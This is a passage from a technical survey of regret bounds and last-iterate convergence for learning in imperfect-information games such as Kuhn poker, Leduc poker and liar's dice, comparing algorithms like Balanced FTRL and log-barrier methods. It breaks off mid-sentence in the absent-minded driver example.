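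One can also combine the constructions by having each of $m$ cards start its own full tree. The learner then faces $m$ separate bandits, and the regret is still of order $\sqrt{XAT}$.

### Why an opponent with one action is enough

In all these games the opponent has a single action, so $B=1$ and the opponent cannot hurt the learner. All the regret comes from noise. An adversary could behave like this passive opponent, so the lower bound applies against adversaries too. When all infosets have the same number of actions, Balanced FTRL achieves regret of the same order against every adversary, up to logarithmic factors, so the worst-case regret against an adversary is at most logarithmic factors larger than against an opponent that does nothing.

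The game in the theorem is chosen after $T$ is fixed, so that the better arm's advantage is about $\sqrt{K/T}$. In any one such game, the advantage stays the same as $T$ grows, so a learner eventually finds the better arm and its regret can grow much more slowly than $\sqrt T$. An adversary can keep the regret growing by changing which arm is better.

The limit of order $1/\varepsilon^2$ comes from learning through sampled episodes. Fiegel and colleagues note that when a program knows the whole game, some methods reach accuracy $\varepsilon$ in on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ iterations. Each iteration passes through the game tree and uses exact losses, so there is no sampling noise to average out.

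### One choice, rewarded H times

Fiegel and colleagues prove a larger lower bound for games in which infosets may have different numbers of actions. Their proof uses a game in which the learner chooses among $K$ actions at the first step and has only forced moves after that. Each later step gives the same reward as the first.

With ten steps and 100 opening actions, the tree has 100 real actions and 900 forced ones, so $A_{\mathcal X}=1{,}000$. The forced moves enlarge the tree but give the learner no new information. The game is a bandit with 100 arms, each giving a reward of 0 or 10, so the regret is of order $10\sqrt{100\,T}=100\sqrt T$. The earlier formula, $\sqrt{A_{\mathcal X}T}$, would give only about $32\sqrt T$.

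In general $K$ is about $A_{\mathcal X}/H$, and the order of the regret is

$$H\sqrt{KT}=\sqrt{HA_{\mathcal X}T}.$$

To get within $\varepsilon$ of the best total payoff, the learner must be within $\varepsilon/H$ at each step. This takes on the order of $K(H/\varepsilon)^2=HA_{\mathcal X}/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For two players, the bound becomes $H(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$.

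This requires a tree with at least $2H$ actions. If $A_{\mathcal X}=H$, every move is forced and the regret is zero. Between these sizes, the hard game begins with forced moves and then offers one choice between two actions, which yields rewards over the remaining $A_{\mathcal X}-H$ steps.

Repeating the reward does not help much when every infoset must have $A\ge2$ actions, because the tree keeps branching after the important choice. If the choice is complete $m$ steps before the end, the game has $A^{H-m}$ arms, each rewarded $m+1$ times. Its regret is of order

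$$(m+1)A^{-m/2}\sqrt{A^HT}.$$

For $A=2$, the factor in front of the square root is largest at $m=2$, where it equals 1.5, and it is smaller for larger $A$. This is why the rate for a fixed number of actions has no factor of $H$.

These bounds also cover guarantees that hold only with high probability. For any algorithm and any $\delta<1/4$, there is a game in which the regret is at least of order $\sqrt{HA_{\mathcal X}T\log(1/(4\delta))}$ with probability at least $\delta$, provided that $T$ is large enough. The proof compares a neutral game, in which all arms are equally good, with $K$ games in which one arm is better by $\Delta$:

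1. In the neutral game, the learner can give at most one arm more than half of its play, and it tries an average arm $T/K$ times.
2. Making arm $k$ better changes the probability of a given record of play by a factor of $1+2\Delta$ or $1-2\Delta$ for each time the learner tried that arm. Nothing else in the record matters.
3. If $\Delta$ is of order $\sqrt{K\log(1/(4\delta))/T}$, these factors are too weak to rule out the neutral game's typical records. In at least one of the $K$ games, the learner still gives the better arm at most half of its play with probability greater than $\delta$.
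4. It then loses at least $T\Delta H/2$.

The rewards in this construction are deterministic. Chance draws a hidden string of $K$ zeros and ones at the start, and the reward for action $k$ is the $k$th digit. All $2^K$ strings belong to the same infoset, so the rewards look random to the learner. Hidden information alone can therefore create the noise that makes learning slow.

### The algorithms side by side

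The table gives each bound without logarithms and numerical constants.

| Algorithm | Regret | Episodes for an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium | Needs the tree? | Covers a live adversary? | Type of guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farina and Sandholm | $T^{3/4}$, times a constant for the game | $1/\varepsilon^4$, times a constant for the game | No | Yes | High probability |
| Farina and colleagues | $(\varphi+\sqrt D)A_{\mathcal X}^{3/2}\sqrt T$ | No guarantee | Yes | Yes | Expectation |
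| Zhang and Sandholm | None | $1/\varepsilon^2$, times a constant for the game | No | No | High probability |
| IXOMD | $X\sqrt{HAT}$ | $H(X^2A+Y^2B)/\varepsilon^2$ | No | Yes | High probability |
| Balanced OMD | $\sqrt{H^3XAT}$ | $H^3(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes | Yes | High probability |
| Balanced CFR | $\sqrt{H^3XAT}$ over $T$ rounds, maintained policies only | $H^4(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes | No | High probability |
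| Balanced FTRL | $\sqrt{HA_{\mathcal X}T}$ | $H(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes | Yes | High probability |
| Balanced FTRL, fixed number of actions | $\sqrt{A_{\mathcal X}T}$ | $(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes | Yes | High probability |
| Adaptive FTRL | $H\sqrt{A_{\mathcal X}T}$ | $H^2(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$ | No | Yes | High probability |
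| LocalOMD, best sampling policy | $\sqrt{H^3A_{\mathcal X}T}$, maintained policies only | $H^3(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes | No | High probability |
| Maiti and colleagues | $\sqrt{ZT\log S}$ | $Z\log S/\varepsilon^2$ for trees of equal size | Yes | Yes | High probability |
| DP-EFB | $\sqrt{A_{\mathcal X}T\log S}/\alpha$ | No guarantee | Yes | Oblivious only | Expectation |
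| **Lower bound, fixed number of actions** | $\sqrt{A_{\mathcal X}T}$ | $(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$ | | | |
| **Lower bound, varying number of actions** | $\sqrt{HA_{\mathcal X}T}$ | $H(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$ | | | |

Four rows use a different payoff scale. Both algorithms by Farina and co-authors, the algorithm of Maiti and colleagues, and DP-EFB assume that an episode's total payoff lies in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, while the other regret bounds allow it to be as large as $H$. Multiplying the regret in those four rows by $H$ makes them comparable with the rest. This increases the number of episodes by a factor of $H^4$ for Farina and Sandholm's algorithm and $H^2$ for that of Maiti and colleagues. Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm also receives the hidden states during learning, while the algorithms of Maiti and colleagues and of Farina and colleagues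 receive only the total payoff.

Balanced FTRL matches both lower bounds up to logarithms and constants, but these can be large. For games with two steps and 12 actions, the size of Kuhn poker, the explicit constants in the proof of Fiegel and colleagues give a lower bound of about 450 on the regret after a million episodes with $\delta=0.01$. The upper bound for Balanced FTRL is about 47,000. The bounds differ by a factor of about 100, which corresponds to a factor of about 10,000 in the number of episodes, so the best possible result for games of this size could still lie within a wide range.

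It is also unclear how much a poor sampling policy must slow learning. The bound for LocalOMD grows with $\sqrt{\kappa(\mu^s)T}$, where $\kappa(\mu^s)$ measures how badly the sampling policy $\mu^s$ explores the tree. Fiegel and colleagues ask whether a matching lower bound exists for each tree and sampling policy.

### Where the papers disagree

Papers in this field often state each other's results differently. The largest discrepancy concerns the total-payoff algorithm of Farina and colleagues. Bai and colleagues list it as needing order $(X^4A^3+Y^4B^3)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, which they obtain by choosing a different learning rate in the original theorem and bounding the starting distance by order $X$. Kozuno and colleagues list a gap of order $(XA+YB)/\sqrt T$, which corresponds to order $(X^2A^2+Y^2B^2)/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. For one player in Kuhn poker, the first formula gives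 $10{,}368/\varepsilon^2$ and the second $144/\varepsilon^2$.

The original regret bound is at least $\sqrt{XA}$ times as large as Kozuno and colleagues' version. It also bounds only the pseudo-regret, which is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium in self-play, so the table lists no number of episodes for their algorithm.

For Zhang and Sandholm's algorithm, Bai and colleagues quote on the order of $S^2AB/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $S$ is the number of hidden states. Kozuno and colleagues quote a gap of order $(X\sqrt A+Y\sqrt B)/\sqrt T$, which does not depend on $S$. Zhang and Sandholm's own result is a certified gap that shrinks like $\sqrt{\log T/T}$, with a constant that depends on the game's chance moves and payoffs.

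There are smaller differences too:

- **IXOMD:** Fiegel and colleagues quote a factor of $H^2$ in the number of episodes, but the theorem of Kozuno and colleagues implies only $H$.
- **Balanced CFR:** Fiegel and colleagues give $H^4$ in their main comparison and $H^3$ in an appendix. In the original paper, $H^3$ is the factor for rounds and $H^4$ the factor for episodes.
- **Earlier forms of Monte Carlo CFR:** Kozuno and colleagues credit them with a gap of order $(X\sqrt A+Y\sqrt B)/\sqrt T$. According to Bai and colleagues, the 2020 analysis bounds only the difference between true and estimated regret, so it does not give a complete guarantee.

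### From rates to numbers of episodes

Fiegel and colleagues and Fiegel and colleagues, in their later paper on LocalOMD, test their algorithms on Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice. In liar's dice, the players roll dice in secret and take turns making higher and higher claims about all the dice, until one of them challenges the other's claim. Both players have the same number of actions in each game, so the basic rate is easy to calculate:

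| Game | Total actions per player | $(A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y})/\varepsilon^2$ for $\varepsilon=0.1$ | For $\varepsilon=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 2,400 | 240,000 |
| Leduc poker | 1,092 | 218,400 | 21.8 million |
| Liar's dice | 24,570 | 4.9 million | 491 million |

An accuracy of 0.1 is not very demanding. In Kuhn poker, it means the two players could still gain a total of 0.4 chips per hand by switching to their best responses.

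These figures omit factors of $H$, logarithms and constants, so they are not predictions. In Kuhn poker, the guarantee for Balanced FTRL at $\varepsilon=0.01$ requires 88 million hands, about 370 times the figure in the table. In Leduc poker, the constants and logarithms in the general theorem for Balanced FTRL multiply the basic figure by about 700 if each player's bound may fail with probability 0.01. The guarantee then requires 156 million episodes times $H$, even for $\varepsilon=0.1$.

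### Tests of the regret-minimising algorithms

Fiegel and colleagues compared IXOMD, Balanced OMD, Balanced FTRL with Shannon entropy, Adaptive FTRL, and a modified Adaptive FTRL whose learning rates start lower and shrink more slowly. The games came from OpenSpiel, an open-source library for research on games. They measured the exploitability gap of the average policies after different numbers of episodes, with rewards scaled to between 0 and 1.

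The learning rates from the theorems worked badly in tests. They are chosen for the worst game of a given size, and the results were barely better than the theoretical bounds. Fiegel and colleagues therefore tuned the overall learning rate separately for each algorithm and game with a grid search, which tries a range of values and keeps the best. They set the base IX constant to a twentieth of the learning rate.

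After tuning, all the algorithms performed about equally well, though Adaptive FTRL was slightly worse than the others and its modified version was slightly better on average. Fiegel and colleagues think Adaptive FTRL's very high initial learning rates help it early on but then take too long to decrease.

In theory, the differences should be much larger. IXOMD's bound on the number of episodes is larger than Balanced FTRL's by a factor of order $X$. Infosets in Leduc poker have at most three actions, so $X$ is at least 364.

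The tuning may explain part of this. In a fairly even tree, IXOMD gets the better rate if its constants are suitable, and a grid search can find such constants. A grid search could not do this in a very uneven tree, where different parts need different constants.

### Tests of LocalOMD

Fiegel and colleagues compared two versions of LocalOMD, with different learning rates, against Balanced CFR and Balanced FTRL on the same three games. They again tuned each algorithm with a grid search. To make the comparison fair, they counted every episode, including those in which a player only explored. This puts LocalOMD and Balanced CFR at a disadvantage, since both need several episodes for each update of the two players' policies.

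The two versions of LocalOMD performed similarly, and both consistently beat Balanced CFR. Fiegel and colleagues attribute Balanced CFR's weaker performance mainly to its need for separate episodes for each layer of the tree. This agrees with the theory, in which Balanced CFR needs more episodes by a factor of $H$.

The comparison with Balanced FTRL was closer. Balanced FTRL did better than LocalOMD in liar's dice but worse in Leduc poker, although its theoretical bound on the number of episodes is smaller by a factor of $H^2$.

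### What the tests can show about the bounds

In these three games, the order of the worst-case bounds is a poor guide to which tuned algorithm will do best. The good results are consistent with a lower bound, which only requires that some game of the same size be hard. They also cannot show that IXOMD's extra factor is always absent. Testing this would require games designed to be difficult for IXOMD, such as those with very uneven trees.

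All these tests also use self-play. For algorithms that play their current policies, the measured gap is exactly the sum of the two players' regrets divided by $T$, so the curves measure regret, but only against another learner that is trying to lower its own. An adversary that knows the learner's policy and changes its own to maximize the learner's regret could produce very different curves. For LocalOMD and Balanced CFR, the gap also leaves out whatever the players lose while exploring.

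Tuning is also easier in self-play. A grid search plays the same game many times with different learning rates, and the reported episode counts exclude the discarded runs. A learner facing a live opponent would take real losses in those runs, and the opponent might play differently from one run to the next.

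## Convergence of the current policy instead of the average

When two low-regret learners play each other, their average policies approach an equilibrium, but their current policies may never do so. Averaging takes little computation when a policy is a table, but *The Harder Path* points out that it is unclear how to average policies that are neural networks. The average also doesn't protect a player who is still learning, because the opponent faces the current policy. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, argues that players who learn while their strategies are in use need guarantees on the current strategies.

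The current policy is also called the last iterate. An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if the exploitability gap of its current policy tends to zero. This requirement is demanding because it rules out even occasional bad play late in learning.

### Cycles in matching pennies

In matching pennies, let $p$ be the learner's probability of heads and $q$ the opponent's. The exploitability gap is $|p-\frac12|+|q-\frac12|$. Suppose both players use mirror descent with entropy, see their exact losses and take very small steps. The learner moves towards the side that the opponent favours, and the opponent moves away from the side that the learner favours. Starting from $p=0.8$ and $q=0.5$, they pass through these policies in order:

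| $p$ | $q$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.45 |

The players then return to their starting policies and repeat the cycle. The product $p(1-p)q(1-q)$ stays at 0.04 throughout, so the policies never converge to the equilibrium at $p=q=\frac12$. The averages of $p$ and $q$ over a full cycle are both exactly $\frac12$. With larger steps, the current policies drift away from the equilibrium.

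Optimistic methods fix this when the players see every loss. Each player acts as though the next loss vector will equal the latest one, which dampens the cycle. In *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games*, Lee, Kroer and Luo (2021) prove that several such methods converge in multi-step games with perfect recall, some exponentially fast. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) report in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* that, with exact losses, the current policies can have a gap of order $1/t$ after $t$ episodes, the same order as the averages.

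### Why trajectory feedback makes it harder

If the players see only their own actions and payoffs, the current policies converge more slowly than the averages. *The Harder Path* proves that no algorithm can guarantee that the gap of its current policies falls faster than $t^{-1/4}$ in every game, whereas average policies achieve $t^{-1/2}$. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes 100 million episodes with the current policies and 10,000 with the averages.

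The proof uses a family of games with two actions per player. Every reward is 0 or 1, with these averages:

| Learner's action | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/3+\theta$ | $2/3-\theta$ |
| 2 | $2/3$ | $1/3$ |

The number $\theta$ lies between $-1/12$ and $1/12$. The opponent's only equilibrium policy is to play each action half the time, whatever $\theta$ is. The learner's equilibrium policy depends on $\theta$, and plays action 1 with probability 0.59 if $\theta=0.05$ and 0.43 if $\theta=-0.05$. If the learner doesn't know the sign of $\theta$, its policy is exploitable by at least $|\theta|/2$ in at least one of the two games.

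To find out the sign, the learner needs the opponent to play badly. If the opponent plays its action 1 with probability $\frac12+\rho$, the learner's action 1 earns

$$\frac12-\frac{\rho}{3}+2\rho\theta$$

on average, and its action 2 earns $\frac12+\frac\rho3$. At $\rho=0$, both actions win half the time whatever $\theta$ is, so the learner gets no information about it. But if the opponent's policy converges to equilibrium, $\rho$ must go to zero.

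The exponent 1/4 comes from balancing these two effects. Suppose an algorithm guarantees a gap of order $t^{-a}$. In the game with $\theta=0$, the gap is at least $|\rho|/3$, so $\rho$ must also be of order $t^{-a}$. Each episode provides information about the sign of $\theta$ in proportion to $(\rho\theta)^2$, which adds up to order $\theta^2T^{1-2a}$ after $T$ episodes. If $|\theta|$ is about $T^{a-1/2}$, this is too little to tell the two games apart, so the learner's policy is exploitable by an amount of order $T^{a-1/2}$ in one of them. The guarantee allows only $T^{-a}$, so $a$ can be at most 1/4.

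This limit does not apply to average policies, because the opponent can play badly for long stretches as long as its mistakes cancel out. With $\rho=\frac12$, the learner needs only about $1/\theta^2$ episodes.

The lower bound holds even if the players share a random seed or the opponent can see the learner's actions, as long as the learner can't see the opponent's actions. It also applies to games with several steps, since a matrix game is a tree game with one step.

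### Two optimal rates from one theorem

Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games ...*, cite two optimal rates for this setting: $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation and $t^{-1/4}$ with high probability. Both are consistent with the lower bound in *The Harder Path*, which is really a family of bounds. For any $m$ between 0 and 2, no algorithm can guarantee that

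$$\bigl(\mathbb E[\mathrm{Gap}^m]\bigr)^{1/m}$$

falls faster than $t^{-1/(2+m)}$. Setting $m=1$ gives $t^{-1/3}$ for the expected gap, and $m=2$ gives $t^{-1/4}$ for the root mean square.

The expected gap can fall faster because rare bad episodes hardly affect it. Suppose the opponent in the example usually plays its equilibrium policy, but in episode $t$ switches with probability $t^{-1/3}$ to a policy that always plays action 1. This adds only order $t^{-1/3}$ to the expected gap. After $T$ episodes, the learner has seen about $T^{2/3}$ of these informative episodes, enough to detect a $\theta$ of order $T^{-1/3}$. The root mean square gap would be of order $t^{-1/6}$ under this schedule, because it gives large gaps more weight.

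High-probability bounds usually depend on the failure probability only through a logarithm. Choosing a very small failure probability turns such a bound into a bound on the root mean square, so the $t^{-1/4}$ limit also applies to these high-probability bounds, up to logarithmic factors.

### Exploring and exploiting together

In *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, Cai, Luo and colleagues (2023) gave the first finite convergence rate for current policies under bandit feedback, $t^{-1/8}$ in matrix games. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback* (2024) covers a wider class of games. It proves a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ for the KL divergence from the equilibrium, which implies only the same $t^{-1/8}$ rate for the exploitability gap.

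*The Harder Path* matches its own lower bounds with a simple method. In a small fraction of episodes, both players explore by running Exp3 with IX estimates, and in the rest they play the average of their exploring policies. To match the rate of $t^{-1/4}$, they explore with probability $t^{-1/2}$, or in about 2,000 of the first million episodes. To match $t^{-1/3}$ in expectation, they explore with probability $t^{-1/3}$, or in about 15,000 of the first million.

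The players have to explore in the same episodes, so they draw a shared random number before the first episode. The method also still needs the averages that last-iterate convergence was supposed to avoid, and the players learn nothing in the episodes in which they play those averages.

### Regularised games

Most other methods change the game slightly by giving each player a bonus for randomising, with strength $\tau$. In matching pennies, an entropy bonus turns the cycle into an inward spiral. The regularised game has a single equilibrium, whose exploitability gap in the original game is at most of order $\tau$, up to a factor that depends on the number of actions. A larger $\tau$ makes the players converge faster, but to a worse approximation of an equilibrium of the original game.

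The second algorithm in *The Harder Path* uses a fixed $\tau$ and an entropy bonus. After $t$ episodes, the expected KL divergence from the regularised equilibrium is at most $2(A+B)/(\tau^2t)$, so the policies' distance from it is of order $1/(\tau\sqrt t)$. Choosing $\tau$ of order $T^{-1/4}$ makes this distance of order $\tau$ after $T$ episodes, which gives the optimal rate for the root mean square. The guarantee is weaker earlier in the run. If $T$ is a million, the gap after 10,000 episodes is of order 0.32, compared with 0.1 at the optimal rate.

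The obvious remedy is to lower $\tau$ gradually, but the proof failed with entropy regularisation. As $\tau$ falls, the regularised equilibrium moves, and the players have to follow it. When one player's equilibrium policy in the original game never uses some of that player's actions, the regularised equilibrium can approach the original game's equilibrium too slowly.

For games with several steps, *Learning Imperfect Information Extensive-form Games with Last-iterate Convergence under Bandit Feedback* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combines entropy regularisation with a "virtual transition", which assigns made-up probabilities to the choices of chance and the opponent, like the balanced transition kernel in Balanced FTRL. Weighting the negative entropy by these probabilities makes an efficient approximate update possible.

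They prove a convergence rate of $t^{-1/8}$ under trajectory feedback. Earlier methods for these games either needed full feedback or had no finite-time rate. Ignoring constants, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes 100 million episodes at this rate and 10,000 at a rate of $t^{-1/4}$.

### The log-barrier method

Fiegel and colleagues reach $t^{-1/4}$ with a bonus that decreases over time. They replace entropy with the log-barrier $\Psi(\mu)=-\sum_a\log\mu(a)$, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero. In a matrix game, the learner's loss estimate after episode $t$ is

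$$\tilde\ell^t(a)=\frac{(1-r^t)\,\mathbb 1[a=a^t]}{\mu^t(a)}-\frac{\tau^t}{\mu^t(a)},$$

where $a^t$ is the action it played. The first term is the ordinary importance-weighted loss, without an IX constant. The second is the bonus, which every action receives and which is largest for rarely played actions. A mirror descent step with the log-barrier then gives

$$\frac1{\mu^{t+1}(a)}=\frac1{\mu^t(a)}+\eta^t\tilde\ell^t(a)+\lambda,$$

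with $\lambda$ chosen so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

This update stays stable when probabilities are small. Suppose the learner has two actions, a learning rate of 0.1 and no bonus. It plays an action that had probability 0.001 and suffers a loss of 1. Exp3 multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-100}$, which practically eliminates it. With the log-barrier, $1/\mu$ rises from 1,000 to about 1,100, so the probability falls only to 0.00091.

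The strength of the bonus and the learning rate both decrease:

$$\tau^t=\tau\log\Bigl(\frac{t+T_0}{\delta}\Bigr)(t+T_0)^{-1/4},\qquad\eta^t=\eta\,(t+T_0)^{-3/4},$$

where $\tau$, $\eta$ and $T_0$ are constants and $\delta$ is the failure probability. The bonus has to disappear because it keeps bad actions in play. If an action costs $g$ more than the best one, the regularised learner minimises roughly $g\mu-\tau^t\log\mu$ and so plays it with probability $\tau^t/g$. This costs $\tau^t$ per episode, whether the action is slightly bad or terrible.

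If both players run this algorithm with suitable constants, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the gap is at most

$$2K\tau\log\Bigl(\frac{t+T_0}{\delta}\Bigr)(t+T_0)^{-1/4}$$

in every episode, where $K$ is the total number of actions of both players. The players need neither a shared seed nor a fixed number of episodes.

### The proof through the dual norm

Earlier proofs follow the distance between the current policies and the regularised equilibrium, which moves whenever $\tau$ changes. Fiegel and colleagues instead measure how far the current policies are from satisfying the conditions for that equilibrium. In the regularised equilibrium, all of a player's actions have the same regularised loss $\ell(a)-\tau/\mu(a)$, where $\ell(a)$ is the expected loss of action $a$ against the opponent's current policy. The proof tracks the remaining differences,

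$$d_\tau^2=\min_c\sum_a\mu(a)^2\Bigl(\ell(a)-\frac{\tau}{\mu(a)}-c\Bigr)^2+\text{the same expression for the opponent}.$$

This is a dual norm, meaning that it measures the size of loss vectors instead of distances between policies.

A small $d_\tau$ implies a small exploitability gap. If $d_\tau\le\tau$, each term in the sum is at most $\tau^2$, so

$$0\le\mu(a)\bigl(\ell(a)-c\bigr)\le2\tau$$

for every action. By the left inequality, no action has a loss below $c$. Adding up the right inequality shows that the learner's expected loss exceeds $c$ by at most $2\tau A$. Switching to another policy can therefore gain the learner at most $2\tau A$ and the opponent at most $2\tau B$, so the gap is at most $2\tau K$. In matching pennies with $p=0.6$, $q=0.5$ and $\tau=0.1$, $d_\tau$ is 0.076. The argument then gives a gap of at most 0.8, while the true gap is 0.1.

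It remains to show that $d_\tau$ falls as fast as $\tau^t$. In each episode, the regularisation reduces $d_\tau^2$ by a fraction of order $\eta^t\tau^t$, or about $1/t$. The noise in the loss estimates adds a term of order $(\eta^t)^2$, or $t^{-3/2}$. Leaving out logarithms and random fluctuations, this gives

$$d_{t+1}^2\le\Bigl(1-\frac1t\Bigr)d_t^2+O(t^{-3/2}),$$

so $d_t^2$ is of order $t^{-1/2}$ and $d_t$ is of order $t^{-1/4}$, like $\tau^t$. Lowering $\tau^t$ has little effect on $d_\tau$, because the weights $\mu(a)^2$ cancel the large factors $1/\mu(a)$.

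Other powers of $t$ do not help in this argument. If $\tau^t=t^{-a}$ and $\eta^t=t^{-b}$, the regularisation works in the long run only if $a+b\le1$. The noise keeps $d_t^2$ at order $t^{a-b}$, which must not exceed order $t^{-2a}$, so $b\ge3a$. Together, these conditions again give $a\le1/4$.

The log-barrier also makes the high-probability guarantee possible. In its dual norm, the squared size of the learner's loss estimate is $\mu(a^t)^2\,(1-r^t)^2/\mu(a^t)^2$, which never exceeds 1. With entropy, the weight is $\mu(a^t)$ instead of its square, so the squared size is bounded on average but can be very large in a single episode. Fiegel and colleagues leave open whether other regularisers could work with a decreasing $\tau$, perhaps with guarantees only in expectation.

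### Several steps and large constants

The same method works in games with several steps and perfect recall. The learner applies the log-barrier to the entries of its sequence form, and the same bound holds with $K=A_{\mathcal X}+B_{\mathcal Y}$. This improves the exponent from 1/8, obtained by Zhao and colleagues, to 1/4.

However, each update changes the policy throughout the tree, because every action gets a bonus, even at infosets the learner did not visit. An episode therefore takes time of at least order $K$, whereas IXOMD and Balanced FTRL update only the visited path. Whether a faster exact update exists is an open question.

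The constants are also large. The gap can't exceed 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 1. In Kuhn poker, where $K$ is 24, this takes about seven trillion hands even with $\tau=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, and the theorem requires a larger $\tau$. Fiegel and colleagues conjecture that much smaller constants would be enough in practice. For matrix games with $d$ actions per player, Zhang derives from their proof that the gap is of order $d^2t^{-1/4}$, so reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes order $d^8/\varepsilon^4$ episodes.

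### What changes when the learner sees the opponent's actions

In the lower-bound game with the opponent at equilibrium, the learner's action 1 wins half the time whether $\theta$ is 0.05 or $-0.05$. A learner that sees the opponent's actions can split these results by opponent action. Against the opponent's action 1, the learner's action 1 wins 38% of the time if $\theta=0.05$ and 28% if $\theta=-0.05$, so the learner can tell the two games apart even if the opponent never plays badly.

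Hait and colleagues proved in May 2026 that this information restores the rate of $t^{-1/2}$ in matrix games, with high probability and in every episode. Their algorithm divides play into epochs, each twice as long as the last. At the start of each epoch, the players estimate every entry of the payoff matrix from the previous epoch's data, setting an entry to zero if they have no data for it. They then solve the estimated game with a log-barrier bonus for each player and play the solution for the whole epoch.

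Estimating the matrix and adding some uniform exploration would not be enough. If each player explores with probability $e$, only about $e^2t$ of the $t$ episodes include a pair of actions that neither player normally plays. The estimation error is then of order $1/(e\sqrt t)$, while exploring adds a loss of order $e$ per episode. Balancing the two gives $e=t^{-1/4}$, which leads to the old rate again.

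The players can't simply eliminate bad actions either. Consider a game with these rewards for the learner, who picks the row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\-1&0&\theta\\0&-\theta&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If $\theta$ is small and positive, the pair (3, 3) has a gap of $2\theta$. To estimate this gap, the players need to sample (2, 3) or (3, 2). But action 2 is risky for both players, since either can lose 1 per episode by playing it. If they stop playing it early, they never learn $\theta$.

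The log-barrier makes the player use every action with a suitable probability. A rarely used action has a large estimation error, but it also looks worse than the current policy by a margin that grows as its probability shrinks, and this margin offsets the error. The argument requires that the sampling probabilities not change too much between epochs, and Hait and colleagues prove that no action's probability grows by a factor of more than $16d$.

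In tests on two security games, in which a defender protects targets from attackers, the new algorithm did consistently better than five others, including the log-barrier method of Fiegel and colleagues and the version with uniform exploration. The payoff matrices were 61 by 21 and 39 by 35, and the results covered ten million rounds, averaged over ten runs.

In September 2026, Zhang improved the bound of Hait and colleagues from order $d^2/\sqrt t$ to $\sqrt{d/t}$, which is the best possible up to logarithms. With ten actions per player, this reduces the number of episodes needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ from order $10{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ to $10/\varepsilon^2$. The players run auxiliary learners in the background and play a weighted average of the learners' policies, so the average is the current policy. Learning proceeds in phases, each meant to halve the gap. During a phase, the players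 keep some weight on the policies from the end of the previous one so that the current policy doesn't suddenly get worse.

Both results are for matrix games. In poker, a player never sees the opponent's full plan.

### Facing an opponent that does not cooperate

All the convergence rates in this section assume that both players run the same algorithm. Under trajectory feedback, no learner can guarantee a nearly unexploitable current policy against every opponent. If the opponent always plays each action half the time, the learner's observations look the same in the lower-bound games with $\theta=1/12$ and $\theta=-1/12$. In at least one of these games, the learner's policy is exploitable by at least 1/24 with probability at least 1/2, however many episodes it plays. The learner has zero regret because every policy earns 1/2 per episode against this opponent, but the opponent can start to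 exploit it at any time.

Low regret is still possible against such opponents, but the explore-or-exploit method does not achieve it. Suppose the opponent in matching pennies shows heads whenever the players are supposed to explore and tails in all other episodes. The learner's average policy approaches "always heads", which the learner plays against tails in almost every episode. Always showing tails would have won nearly every time, so the regret is close to $T$.

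Hait and colleagues' algorithm has a similar weakness because it relies on the previous epoch's data. Suppose the learner's first action earns $-0.1$ against column 1 and $-1$ against column 2, and its second action earns $-0.5$ and 0. The opponent plays only column 1 until the last epoch, so the learner estimates the payoffs in column 2 as zero and settles on its first action. The opponent then plays column 2 throughout the last epoch, which makes up half of all episodes. The second action would have earned about $0.3T$ more in total.

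The log-barrier method of Fiegel and colleagues updates after every episode, so it can respond to a change of this kind. Because of its bonus, it loses about $\tau^t$ per bad action in each episode, even against an opponent that never changes. These losses add up to order $T^{3/4}$, while IXOMD and Balanced FTRL have regret of order $\sqrt T$. A standard mirror descent calculation suggests that the pseudo-regret against an adversary is also at most of order $T^{3/4}$, up to logarithms, but the convergence theorems do not cover this case.

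Some papers add a weaker requirement called rationality, which means that the learner approaches a best response whenever the opponent's policy converges. Cai and colleagues aim for this in games where both players see the full state. For the same kind of game, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) proves rationality for an algorithm whose current policies also converge at a rate of $t^{-1/4}$ in self-play, provided that play keeps returning to every state.

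Rationality gives no guarantee against an opponent that keeps changing. It can also move the learner away from equilibrium, as in the earlier matching pennies example, where the opponent always shows heads.

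## Games without perfect recall or a tree structure

Perfect recall makes the learner's loss linear, but it also makes every different history a separate infoset, so a long game may have too many infosets to learn about. A player who forgets has fewer infosets, but the loss may no longer be linear.

### The absent-minded driver

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein discussed the standard example in 1997. A driver going home comes to two exits. He gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second, which leads home, and 1 for driving past both. The exits look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Both decisions therefore belong to the same infoset, and he must continue with the same probability $p$ at each.

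He takes the second exit with probability $p(1-p)$ and passes both with probability $p^2$, so his expected payoff is

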